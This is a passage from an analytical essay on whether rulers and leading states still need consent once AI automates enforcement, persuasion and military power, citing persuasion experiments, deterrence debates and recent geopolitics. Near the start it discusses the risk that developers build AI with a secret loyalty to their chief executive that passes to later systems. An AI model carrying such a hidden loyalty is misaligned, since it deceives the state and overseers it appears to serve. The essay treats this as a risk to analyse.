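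Veitch's argument is theoretical, without data, and it probably overstates how much the lack of loyalty matters. A ruler needs only correct output from a tax database, not devotion. Developers can train an agent to follow orders and retrain it or shut it down if it fails, which serves much the same purpose as punishing people. Forethought considers unwavering AI loyalty technically possible, and even a particular advantage of machines over people. Veitch and Forethought therefore disagree mainly about whether developers can make very capable systems reliable in untested situations. If they can't, a ruler who has dismissed the human guards will have nobody to fall back on.

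### The people who build the systems

Even perfectly reliable AI may serve someone other than the ruler. Forethought warns that a developer could build AI with a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve the state but worked for the developer's chief executive. If these systems helped to train the next generation, they could pass the loyalty on. A ruler could have experts inspect the systems, but he would have to trust the experts. He could buy from several companies so that no single one controlled his army, but he would then depend on more people.

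Suppliers can also refuse openly. In early 2026 the US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. In late February President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked the measures.

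The government could not drop its supplier at once, and Trump's order gave the Defense Department six months to phase out Claude. But within hours of the order, OpenAI, a rival company, announced its own agreement with the department, which it said also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. A single company's refusal therefore gave it some bargaining power, but competition between suppliers limited that power. A government that built its own models would not be bound by such contracts, but its engineers could still resign or sabotage the work.

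These engineers would be far fewer than the soldiers and clerks they replaced. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argued that rulers who depend on many supporters provide public goods such as safety and sound laws, because they cannot afford to reward each supporter privately. Rulers who depend on only a few can pay them directly. By this reasoning, a ruler could need the engineers' cooperation and still have little reason to treat everyone else with restraint.

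Suppose in the model that each check costs 5, so that belief saves 400,000 on monitoring, and that winning the whole population's acceptance costs 2,000,000. Willing people supply cooperation worth 3,000,000 until machines begin to take over their work.

| Share of willing people's work that machines take over | Remaining cooperation benefit | Net value of legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000,000 | +1,400,000 |
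| 25% | 2,250,000 | +650,000 |
| 50% | 1,500,000 | −100,000 |
| 75% | 750,000 | −850,000 |

The ruler stops gaining from legitimacy when machines do about 47 per cent of the administrative work, long before people become unnecessary. At 75 per cent, the ruler could pay the remaining specialists up to 750,000 for their help and still do better than by winning over the whole population.

In the table, all willing work is equally valuable, but the last jobs to be automated may be worth more than the rest. If an AI system drafts a hundred war plans a day and one adviser chooses among them, her carelessness could waste all the drafts. The ruler would then need her honest judgement more than that of any single clerk before her, and high pay alone might not secure it.

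## Could AI make consent cheaper as well?

A ruler who pays 2,000,000 for legitimacy stops gaining from it once machines do about half of the state's work. But much of that money goes on things AI might also make cheaper, such as persuading people, serving them well and hearing their complaints. If the cost fell far enough, even a ruler with automated police might keep paying for legitimacy.

### Rulers who manage information

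Some autocrats found a less violent way to stay in power before AI could help them. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) presents data on leaders who took power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years.

| | Earlier leaders | Leaders who took power in the 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 political killings a year | 62% (took power in the 1980s) | 28% |
| More than 1,000 political prisoners in the worst year | 59% (took power in the 1970s) | 16% |
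| Accused of torturing political prisoners | 96% (took power in the 1980s) | 74% |

Human rights groups watch governments more closely than they used to, so the true decline may be larger. The share of non-democracies with an official ideology also fell, from 42 per cent in 1983 to around 20 per cent in the 1990s and 2000s.

Guriev and Treisman argue that the newer rulers survive by convincing people that they are competent. They censor quietly. In Hungary, for example, Viktor Orbán withheld state advertising from critical radio stations, which left them open to takeover by his allies. In their speeches, five such rulers used words about violence a little over a third as often as seven openly violent dictators, and talked about the economy more than twice as often. Gallup polls from 2006 to 2017 suggest the deception partly works. Where the press was not free, people without a degree were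 up to 8 percentage points more likely than graduates to say it was.

These data show that rulers changed their methods, but not that the new methods cost less. In *A theory of informational autocracy* (2020), Guriev and Treisman model a dictator who can spend on propaganda, censorship, buying off the elite or equipping the police. Money he spends on silencing the elite can't be used to raise living standards.

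The belief such rulers cultivate is also not quite legitimacy. A voter may think the president runs the economy well but feel no duty to obey him. That belief is closer to Hume's "opinion of interest". Guriev and Treisman suggest that a popular autocrat can hold elections to turn his popularity into legitimacy.

Some rulers have failed to keep ruling by spin. In Project Syndicate's interview *Sergei Guriev Says More*, Guriev said that Vladimir Putin returned to rule by fear after his 2022 invasion of Ukraine went badly. Putin's approval rating had already fallen from about 90 per cent after he annexed Crimea in 2014 to 59 per cent by May 2020. Venezuela also turned to rule by fear when Nicolás Maduro succeeded the more charismatic Hugo Chávez. Guriev and Treisman wrote that "spin takes skill to manage", and they thought Putin's team lacked that skill.

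### Persuasion by machine

AI may now supply that skill. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human without being told which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

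| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI systems seem to have won by giving people more information. They replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the experimenters limited an AI system to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than the coached debaters.

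In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

For a ruler, how long the effect lasts matters more than whether AI persuades better than humans do. Five to ten months later, the effect of AI on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders had disappeared. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the human persuaders still had an effect on giving. A ruler who relied on conversations would therefore have to keep having them. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would make the effect last or grow.

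The experiments also tested opinions about policies. A belief that people ought to obey the government may be much harder to create, since it probably forms over years, from school, family and dealings with officials.

Getting people to listen also costs money. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for a typical 14-minute conversation, probably far more than the AI's side cost. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) includes the cost of winning people's attention when comparing chatbots with ordinary American campaigning. It estimates that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by the usual methods. The study used models from late 2024 and early 2025, which persuaded about as well as campaign advertisements. A newer model might do better, but it would not make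 voters any more willing to start a conversation.

A government can avoid some of this expense by influencing the chatbots that people already use. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that commercial models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. They trace such differences to state-controlled media in the models' training data. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media make up 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur-language web data for language models. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use AI alignment techniques, cites reports that some governments, including those of Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran, are developing their own models. This evidence suggests how a state could reach people without paying for their attention,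 but it doesn't show that citizens have become more loyal.

### Services that pay for themselves

A ruler can also win acceptance by governing well, and automation may make this cheaper. The best-measured example comes from India and involves fingerprint recognition, which is simpler than today's AI. In *Building State Capacity* (2016), the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied biometric cards that the state of Andhra Pradesh introduced to pay pensions and public-works wages. The government let them randomise the order in which 157 subdistricts, home to 19 million people, received the cards.

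The cards made wage payments faster and more predictable, and less money went missing on the way. The time workers saved was by itself worth as much as the system cost. Recipients overwhelmingly preferred it to the old system.

Unlike most things a ruler does to win acceptance, this kind of improvement requires the ruler to give up almost nothing. If less money leaks away, better service may even lower R below zero. The people who had been taking the money lost out, and a ruler who depended on them might have had to compensate them.

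But the recipients said they preferred the payment system, not that they felt more obliged to obey the government. Like the farmer whose village gets piped water, they may only have been better off. Better services also lose their effect as people come to expect them. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, warns that people can value a system without accepting that its owners should have so much power. His example is social media companies, which made it far easier to publish and organise but still faced a backlash over who had authorised them to set the rules for speech.

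### A hearing from a machine

Tom Tyler's Chicago interviews suggested that people accept authorities that listen, explain themselves and treat them politely. Officials have limited time for this, but a language model could answer every complaint at length. It is unclear whether being heard by a machine would make people accept an authority in the same way.

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), the legal scholars Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked Americans to rate the fairness of human and AI judges in imaginary legal cases. People rated human judges fairer overall. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision people could understand, and in some comparisons an AI judge seemed no less fair than a human one. People preferred human judges more because they thought them accurate and thorough than because they thought only a human could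 understand a litigant. That preference might weaken if AI systems became known for accuracy.

People seem more reluctant to let AI make political decisions alone. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) described three ways of making European Union policy to 572 people: by politicians, by AI, or by both together. Participants tended to see AI alone as illegitimate. They rated the combination as highly as politicians alone for its procedures and results, but thought politicians alone gave citizens more of a say. A ruler could conclude from this that they should automate most of the work and keep a human minister to announce the decisions.

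These experiments came before most people had used a chatbot, so opinions may have since changed in either direction. Participants also had nothing at stake. Someone who rates an AI judge as fair in a survey might feel differently when it takes away her benefits. Victims of Robodebt, a much simpler system, objected to how it treated them.

Abiri thinks people need reasons they can follow and a credible review of decisions, with the power to correct them. Reasons are easy to give once software can write them, but the power to correct is harder for a ruler to grant, because a ruler who allows real appeals will lose some of them. A selfish ruler would be tempted to hear appeals without letting them change decisions, which Sania and colleagues call a "symbolic safeguard". Most people wouldn't be able to tell this from a real appeal until enough of them had appealed and lost.

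Procedures may also give a ruler less legitimacy than the ruler hopes. Meta, which owns Facebook, set up an Oversight Board that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts and publishes reasons. Abiri argues that such a body can justify how Meta moderates speech but not its power to do so.

### The model with a lower price

Suppose a check costs 1, so belief in the rule saves the ruler only 80,000. Suppose also that machines now supply three-quarters of what willing people used to supply, which leaves a cooperation benefit of 750,000.

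| Price of legitimacy | Net value to the ruler | Net value if machines do all the work |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000,000 | −1,170,000 | −1,920,000 |
| 1,000,000 | −170,000 | −920,000 |
| 500,000 | +330,000 | −420,000 |
| 50,000 | +780,000 | +30,000 |

Although monitoring costs almost nothing here, a ruler would still gain by buying consent at any price below 830,000. Even a ruler who needed nobody's cooperation would pay up to 80,000. If punishment still required people, as it did in Iran, belief in the ruler's legitimacy would save the ruler much more than this.

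This calculation assumes that cheap methods produce as strong a belief as costly restraint did. A price of 500,000 for 1,000,000 subjects allows 0.50 per person, enough for five conversations at 0.10 each. If those conversations raised m from 0 only to 20, the ruler would save 20,000 on checks instead of 80,000. The smaller saving hardly matters when checks cost so little. The greater risk is to the benefit from cooperation, since people with weak convictions may obey without volunteering effort or information.

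### When people find out

Managing public opinion works only while people do not notice it, as Guriev and Treisman acknowledge. In 2000 a tape appeared to implicate Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, in the killing of a journalist. The tape set off demonstrations and contributed to the Orange Revolution of 2004.

People seem bad at noticing false claims in conversation. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt lied to. People also seem about as easy to persuade when they know they are talking to a machine. Chen and colleagues told some participants that their chatbot was an AI and let it pose as a human with others, and it persuaded both groups equally well.

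A human propaganda service can suffer many small scandals, but if a government writes a chatbot's instructions, a single leaked file could reveal this to millions of users at once. They might then distrust even the chatbot's accurate advice about vaccines or floods.

A ruler may survive the exposure of their manipulation. *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (Haifeng Huang, 2018) reports survey experiments in China in which crude propaganda lowered people's opinion of the government but also made them less willing to protest, apparently because it displayed the state's strength. A ruler whose manipulation became obvious might therefore lose people's consent but still keep them quiet. The ruler would then depend on coercion, which automated enforcement would have made cheaper.

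If AI makes persuasion easier, it may also make words less convincing. When every government can produce excellent arguments for trusting it, people can't use those arguments to tell which governments are trustworthy. They could still judge by whether a government gives up some of its power, for example by letting a parliament control the budget. AI could therefore leave some kinds of acceptance as hard to win as before.

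### Rivals with the same tools

Opponents can use persuasive AI too. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it might help small campaigns compete with rich ones. They add that if both sides have the best systems, influence may pass to the companies that build them and decide which positions the systems will argue for.

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models what happens when persuasion becomes cheaper. A ruler needs majority support for its policy and can pay to change people's minds, at a cost that rises ever faster with the share of the public it has to persuade. Suppose getting its way is worth 1 to the ruler and persuading a share x of the public costs 25x². In the last period, when the ruler has no future to consider, it will pay to persuade up to 20 per cent of the public, so it can enact its policy if at least 30 per cent already agree. If AI cuts the cost to a quarter,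 the ruler will pay to persuade up to 40 per cent and needs only 10 per cent to agree at the start.

A ruler that looks ahead does not try to win everyone over, because its preferred policy may change and a nearly even split is the cheapest starting point for a new majority. But when two rivals alternate in power, each has some reason to build a larger majority, because that would be more expensive for the other to overturn. Kunievsky's model has no data behind it and concerns support for policies, but it suggests that cheap persuasion could give a ruler majorities when it needs them without settling people's convictions.

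An autocrat can ban domestic opponents from using AI, but would find it harder to keep out foreign systems. Shutting off the internet is expensive. FREE Policy Briefs, a series on Eastern European economies, cites an estimate that government-imposed outages cost the world $19.7 billion in 2025.

### Consent without concessions

Under Hurd's definition, a belief counts as legitimacy whether a chatbot planted it through misleading claims or a citizen reached it after years of fair treatment. Most moral accounts of legitimacy would reject the planted belief. The philosopher Bernard Williams, for example, held that people's acceptance of a justification for power does not count if the same coercive power produced that acceptance. A selfish ruler might ignore this objection, but if people would abandon the belief on learning how they came by it, the ruler has to pay for secrecy as well as persuasion.

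A Gramscian would draw a harsher conclusion. Gramsci's Jacobins had to make real concessions to win over the peasants. A ruler who could get the same consent by spending 500,000 on persuasion would have no reason to spend 2,000,000 on concessions. The ruler would keep its hegemony, and its subjects would get nothing in return for their consent. It would also need fewer of the teachers, priests and journalists who used to spread its ideas and sometimes had demands of their own.

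Guriev and Treisman's *How Modern Dictators Survive* presents a model in which an incompetent dictator's reputation can improve even while living standards fall, as long as economic shocks are not too large. Such dictators have so far needed educated workers for economic growth, but educated workers tend to become critics. AI that did those workers' jobs might let the economy grow without creating more critics.

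Persuasion works least well on matters people can see for themselves. Guriev and Treisman note that governments struggle to hide a recession from workers who have lost their jobs or taken pay cuts, though Russian officials had some success in blaming foreigners. So a ruler who stopped making concessions would still have to keep most people's incomes from falling, or persuade them to blame someone else.

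## Would a state with a decisive AI lead still need the consent of other states?

A government can watch and fine its own citizens automatically by putting up cameras and taking the money from their accounts. It can't do this in a neighbouring country, where another government runs the roads, banks and courts. The sanctions on Libya worked only while other governments enforced them. A dominant state may be able to use satellites and intercepted messages to find out who is breaking a rule, but detecting violations does not stop them, as Iran's experience with its dress code shows.

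Dominant states have had to rely on foreign governments to enforce many of their rules. A decisive AI lead might end that reliance, but a state would first need a great deal from other states to build that lead.

### Building the lead

The United States cannot build advanced AI alone. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korean companies supply much of the fast memory they need. Some of the money is foreign too. SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi were among the first investors in Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres.

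Most of this is ordinary trade, and the sellers don't need to believe in American leadership to sell. Export controls require more of an ally, because it has to give up sales. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, and in 2023 it restricted some older ones. ASML depends on American parts, so the Dutch may have agreed partly because the United States could have hurt the company.

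A state building a lead must also avoid frightening its rivals into attacking first. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might reassure its rivals. They use "trampling" to mean using overwhelming AI-based power to threaten another country's survival. A government that expected this might start a war to prevent it, even at the risk of nuclear escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) mentions sabotage and missile strikes as options for states that fear being left behind.

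Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean a decision not to trample adversaries even if it became easy, which the United States would have to make believable in advance. They argue that restraint is in the United States' own interest, because war with a near-equal would be so destructive that avoiding it may be worth more than keeping the option to trample. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war.

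Partial reassurance can be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival would lose 1,000 if it were trampled and 400 if it fought a preventive war. It attacks if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 40 per cent. It sees a 75 per cent chance that a decisive lead is possible, an 80 per cent chance that the United States would get one, and a 75 per cent chance that the United States would then use that lead to trample it. Multiplied together, these give a 45 per cent chance of being trampled, so the rival attacks. If American restraint lowers only the last figure to 60 per cent, the total falls to 36 per cent and the rival does not attack.

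Patell and Guest suggest several steps that need no new technology. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their AI systems should behave. Presidents could appoint military leaders with a record of restraint, and Congress could demand more say over first strikes and secret weapons programmes. The wording of such laws would matter, because an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and end within a day. A 2014 bill's definition of a significant armed conflict would exclude such an attack, since it covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

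The United States would give up little by taking these steps, compared with the bargains it struck after 1945, so a rival might not find them convincing. Some of the steps could backfire, since new rules for AI-designed weapons may lead others to think that such weapons are close.

The leading state also has to deal with other states' unfounded fears. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what it can do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that weaker states losing ground might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons, as the Soviet "dead hand" system partly did. The leading state would face that risk even if it never meant to attack anyone.

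### What a promise is worth once the lead exists

A state that keeps its promises while building a lead may break them afterwards. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem and model it as a game between two states. State A, which is ahead, promises restraint, and State B then decides whether to attack. If B doesn't attack, A obtains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. An aggressive A would gain V from exploiting the advantage but lose m as a penalty for breaking its word, so it keeps the promise only if m is at least as large as V. B can work this out in advance, so the promise reassures B only if the penalty is that large.

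The figures below are invented, but they show how both sides of the comparison move against restraint.

| | Gain from breaking the promise | Penalty other states can impose | Net gain from breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the lead is being built | 100 | 300 | −200 |
| Large lead, others can still retaliate | 1,000 | 300 | +700 |
| Decisive lead, others cannot retaliate | 1,000 | 30 | +970 |

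To keep its legitimacy, a state has to restrain itself and give up some gains. Those gains are ten times as large in the last row as in the first, while the penalty it avoids through restraint is a tenth as large.

The penalty falls because a bad reputation hurts a state only through what others later do, such as refusing to trade, lend bases or sign the next treaty. China showed how effective such a refusal can be in 2025, when it restricted exports of rare-earth metals, which American manufacturers needed. In a truce that autumn, Washington suspended a new export control and China suspended its newest restrictions. A state that could make whatever it needed, and that nobody could hurt by force, would have little reason to fear such refusals.

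Patell and Guest think a state with a decisive AI lead would still face some penalty for breaking its promises, because ruling the world as a tyrant may be worse than growing rich among willing partners. They doubt this penalty would be enough to deter it. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary either, especially if the United States gained from it.

Spending money early to show good faith does not solve the problem. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, so it would pay just as readily and break its promise later. Even if the promise is sincere, the officials who made it may leave office, or want more once they could have it.

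A state could make a stronger promise by putting something valuable at risk. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked another country, the host could destroy the chips. But the host would have to act before American forces seized them, and the loss would have to do the United States serious harm. Chips that are very valuable today might matter little to a country whose economy AI had made many times larger.

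Other proposals try to remove the option of attacking altogether. *Treaty-Following AI*, for example, describes AI agents that refuse orders that would breach a treaty. Rivals would need to check that no secret system lacked the restriction, and nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse such orders reliably. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a guarantee not to develop technology that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. The guarantee could cover foreseeable missile defences, but by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared, the weaker states might be too far behind to object, so they would have good reason to reject the offer.

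A leading state has more reason to show restraint if its lead might not last. It has to choose before it knows whether the lead will last, and therefore whether it is decisive. Suppose the state could gain 1,000 by exploiting other states now, but they would inflict losses of 3,000 in return if they ever caught up. Restraint is the better choice if the chance of their catching up is more than one in three. It works as insurance, much as Ikenberry thought it did for a victor that expected to decline.

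The leader can affect that chance, though. If it used its lead to destroy rivals' data centres, they would be less likely to catch up, and the insurance would be worth less. Restraint leaves them free to keep building. Patell and Guest think this helps stability, since it may restore a balance of power, but a ruler who wanted to stay dominant would see it as a drawback.

### Could anyone get so far ahead?

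How much this matters depends on whether a decisive lead is possible. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney estimates that a country that alone develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would have a more than 50 per cent chance of gaining such a lead, but gives no calculation for the figure. The country might outgrow the rest of the world economically, invent new weapons or find a way to stop nuclear retaliation. A commenter on the essay who had also studied the question put the chance below 10 per cent. Patell and Guest report that a forthcoming work by Coates also finds a decisive advantage unlikely, because too many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once.

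The disagreement is mostly about nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which would let it subdue even nuclear powers. The leading state would stop needing other states' consent only if it had a strategic monopoly.

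The political scientist James Fearon, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI could give a state such dominance over others. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with those of South Korea, China and the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous for any of them. The United States, despite its enormous arsenal, has also been unable to make North Korea stop its weapons programme. Fearon compares conflicts between conventional powers to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflicts between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome.

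An attacker could escape this only by destroying nearly every weapon at the first attempt, in an operation that nobody can rehearse. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of an interview with the two researchers, gives the example of a strike that destroys 95 per cent of China's roughly 600 warheads, which would leave 30. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities in advance, so even a perfect missile shield might not be enough.

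Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that the cost of missile defense has protected nuclear arsenals more than physics has. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. Much of an interceptor's price is engineering and paperwork. If AI did that work and cut the price to $100,000, the side with better AI could add interceptors faster than its rival could afford to add missiles. Pimpale thinks this could happen by the mid-2030s, with radar satellites and underwater drones tracking the submarines that carry many of the surviving warheads.

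Pimpale shows why an arsenal that is safe today may not stay safe, but interceptors can be cheap without being reliable, and a leader deciding whether to start a nuclear war needs to know that the whole system will work. Fearon's countermeasures take time to build. A rival a few months behind could probably build them in time, but one that discovered it was ten years behind might not. On balance, a strategic monopoly looks unlikely, but it becomes more likely the faster and more secretly one state pulls ahead.

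Dominance below the nuclear level is easier to imagine. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that even if deterrence holds, the AI leader could expect to win proxy wars, because no nuclear power will risk its own destruction for a distant ally. The leader would then need some consent from China or Russia, or at least have to bargain with them, but it might overpower a country that has neither nuclear weapons nor a protector willing to use them.

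Governing a country takes much more than overpowering it. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq despite its military strength. He expects people to treat any message that suits the conqueror as AI-generated propaganda, which would strengthen nationalist resistance. He also thinks that an army built around advanced AI would be limited by its need for constant resupply. Its rivals, he expects, would find defences against each new weapon, as both sides in Ukraine have done by using jamming and netting against drones. His argument assumes that an occupier needs some cooperation from the occupied. Automated police would reduce that need, as they would at home, but the occupier would have to install and protect them among people trying to break them.

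### Punishing through other countries' networks

A dominant state may not have to occupy other countries if they run on its systems. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, 2019) describes how a state that controls the centre of a network, such as the one banks use to send payment instructions, can watch what passes through it and shut others out. The state can then detect and punish disobedience without stationing officers abroad.

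In 2018 the United States left the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme and restored its sanctions, against the wishes of Britain, France and Germany. That November, after American pressure, SWIFT, the Belgian company that runs the main bank-messaging network, cut off a number of Iranian banks. The Europeans set up a separate payment channel, which completed one transaction before they closed it in 2023. The United States had punished Iran severely without its allies' consent, but it didn't get the obedience it wanted. In 2019 Iran began to enrich uranium beyond the agreement's limits.

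Withholding shared intelligence has worked faster. In March 2025 the United States stopped giving Ukraine intelligence and weapons. About a week later Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States resumed its help. Ukraine was at war and could not replace what it had lost, and the proposal asked for much less than surrender.

These cases suggest how AI might be used, although none of them involved cutting a government off from AI. A country whose hospitals, tax office and army all ran on American models would find it very hard to refuse Washington anything for long, though how hard would depend on the alternatives. When OpenAI blocked access to its models from China in July 2024, Chinese companies immediately offered customers their own models. A threat to cut off access works only if the leader's AI is much better than the next best, or if switching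 would take longer than the customer can wait.

Using the threat also encourages others to leave. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after President Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself, but that autumn the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative. Moving a single court to new software is much easier than moving a country's whole administration. A dominant state that wanted to control others this way would therefore do best to appear harmless, and so keep its promises, until they depended on it.

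### What the United States has gained and paid since 2025

Since January 2025, the United States has put tariffs on its allies, threatened to take Greenland from Denmark and attacked Iran without UN authorisation. It has no decisive AI lead, but its experience gives some idea of what a dominant state gains and loses when others stop expecting it to follow the rules.

The United States has gained a good deal from its allies. In June 2025 NATO's members agreed to raise defence and related spending to 5 per cent of national output by 2035. Earlier American presidents had struggled to get them to 2 per cent. In July the European Union accepted a 15 per cent American tariff on most of its exports, promised to drop its own tariffs on American industrial goods and did not retaliate. Fear of Russia partly explains both decisions, since it gave Europeans their own reason to rearm and made them reluctant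 to quarrel with the United States, which protects them.

The costs are harder to add up. The Pew Research Center found in spring 2025 that opinions of the United States had worsened since the previous year in 15 of the 24 countries it surveyed. In Canada, the share of people with a favourable view fell from 54 to 34 per cent. Such surveys measure whether people like a country, not whether they think its leadership ought to be followed.

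Governments' purchases are a better guide. In 2025 the European Union created a €150 billion loan fund for weapons and limited parts from most outside countries, including the United States, to 35 per cent of a product's cost. Spain ruled out buying the American F-35 fighter. Denmark, whose territory Washington had threatened, chose a Franco-Italian air defence system over the American Patriot, citing price and delivery times. But it found American aircraft hard to do without, and a month later it ordered 16 more F-35s.

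European governments are also investing in their own technology. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment could reconfigure...* (2026), a Chatham House paper, suggests that this may soon challenge the assumption that only the United States and China can compete in AI. If so, American unreliability would be reducing the European dependence that the United States could exploit if it had a decisive AI lead.

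Some allies have also begun to withhold information. In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that they now sometimes kept things from their American counterparts, although they still described the relationship as good. The following month CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it thought American strikes on them were illegal. The American secretary of state disputed the report. Budgets do not record the warnings that allies withhold, so the American government may not know what it has lost.

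Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, described the change in January 2026 as "a rupture, not a transition". He told the World Economic Forum that countries like his had always known that the strongest states exempted themselves from the rules when it suited them. They went along because American power also provided benefits such as open sea lanes and a stable financial system. On his account, much of what looked like belief in the American order was a bargain that both sides found convenient to describe in nobler terms.

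The war against Iran shows some of what a powerful state can lose without other states' consent. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that Spain, Italy and France did not let American aircraft use their bases or airspace to attack Iran. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, promised full cooperation with allies, but only within "international legality". Italy turned away American bombers from the Sigonella base in Sicily, according to L'Orient Today, because Washington had not asked for clearance or consulted Italian commanders, as treaties on the bases required. Kamil Zwolski wrote in RUSI's *Trump lashes out at Europe* (2026) that the Europeans objected to the lack of a UN resolution, of evidence of an imminent Iranian attack and of consultation with NATO allies.

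These refusals barely slowed the war. Reuters' *Spain refuses to let US use bases for Iran attacks* (2026) reported that 15 American aircraft had left the Spanish bases and that at least seven of them had landed at Ramstein in Germany. Most European bases kept supporting the operation, and Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, cited a Wall Street Journal report that political dissent had largely failed to constrain it. Britain refused at first but then allowed flights that it called defensive. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases* (2026) doubted that anyone could keep defensive flights separate from offensive ones in the middle of a war.

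Each refusal did little harm to the United States because another ally had agreed. Germany let the aircraft that left Spain land there. If Germany and Britain had also refused, American commanders would have had to rely more on aircraft carriers, on Gulf bases within easy reach of Iran's missiles, and on bombers flying from the United States.
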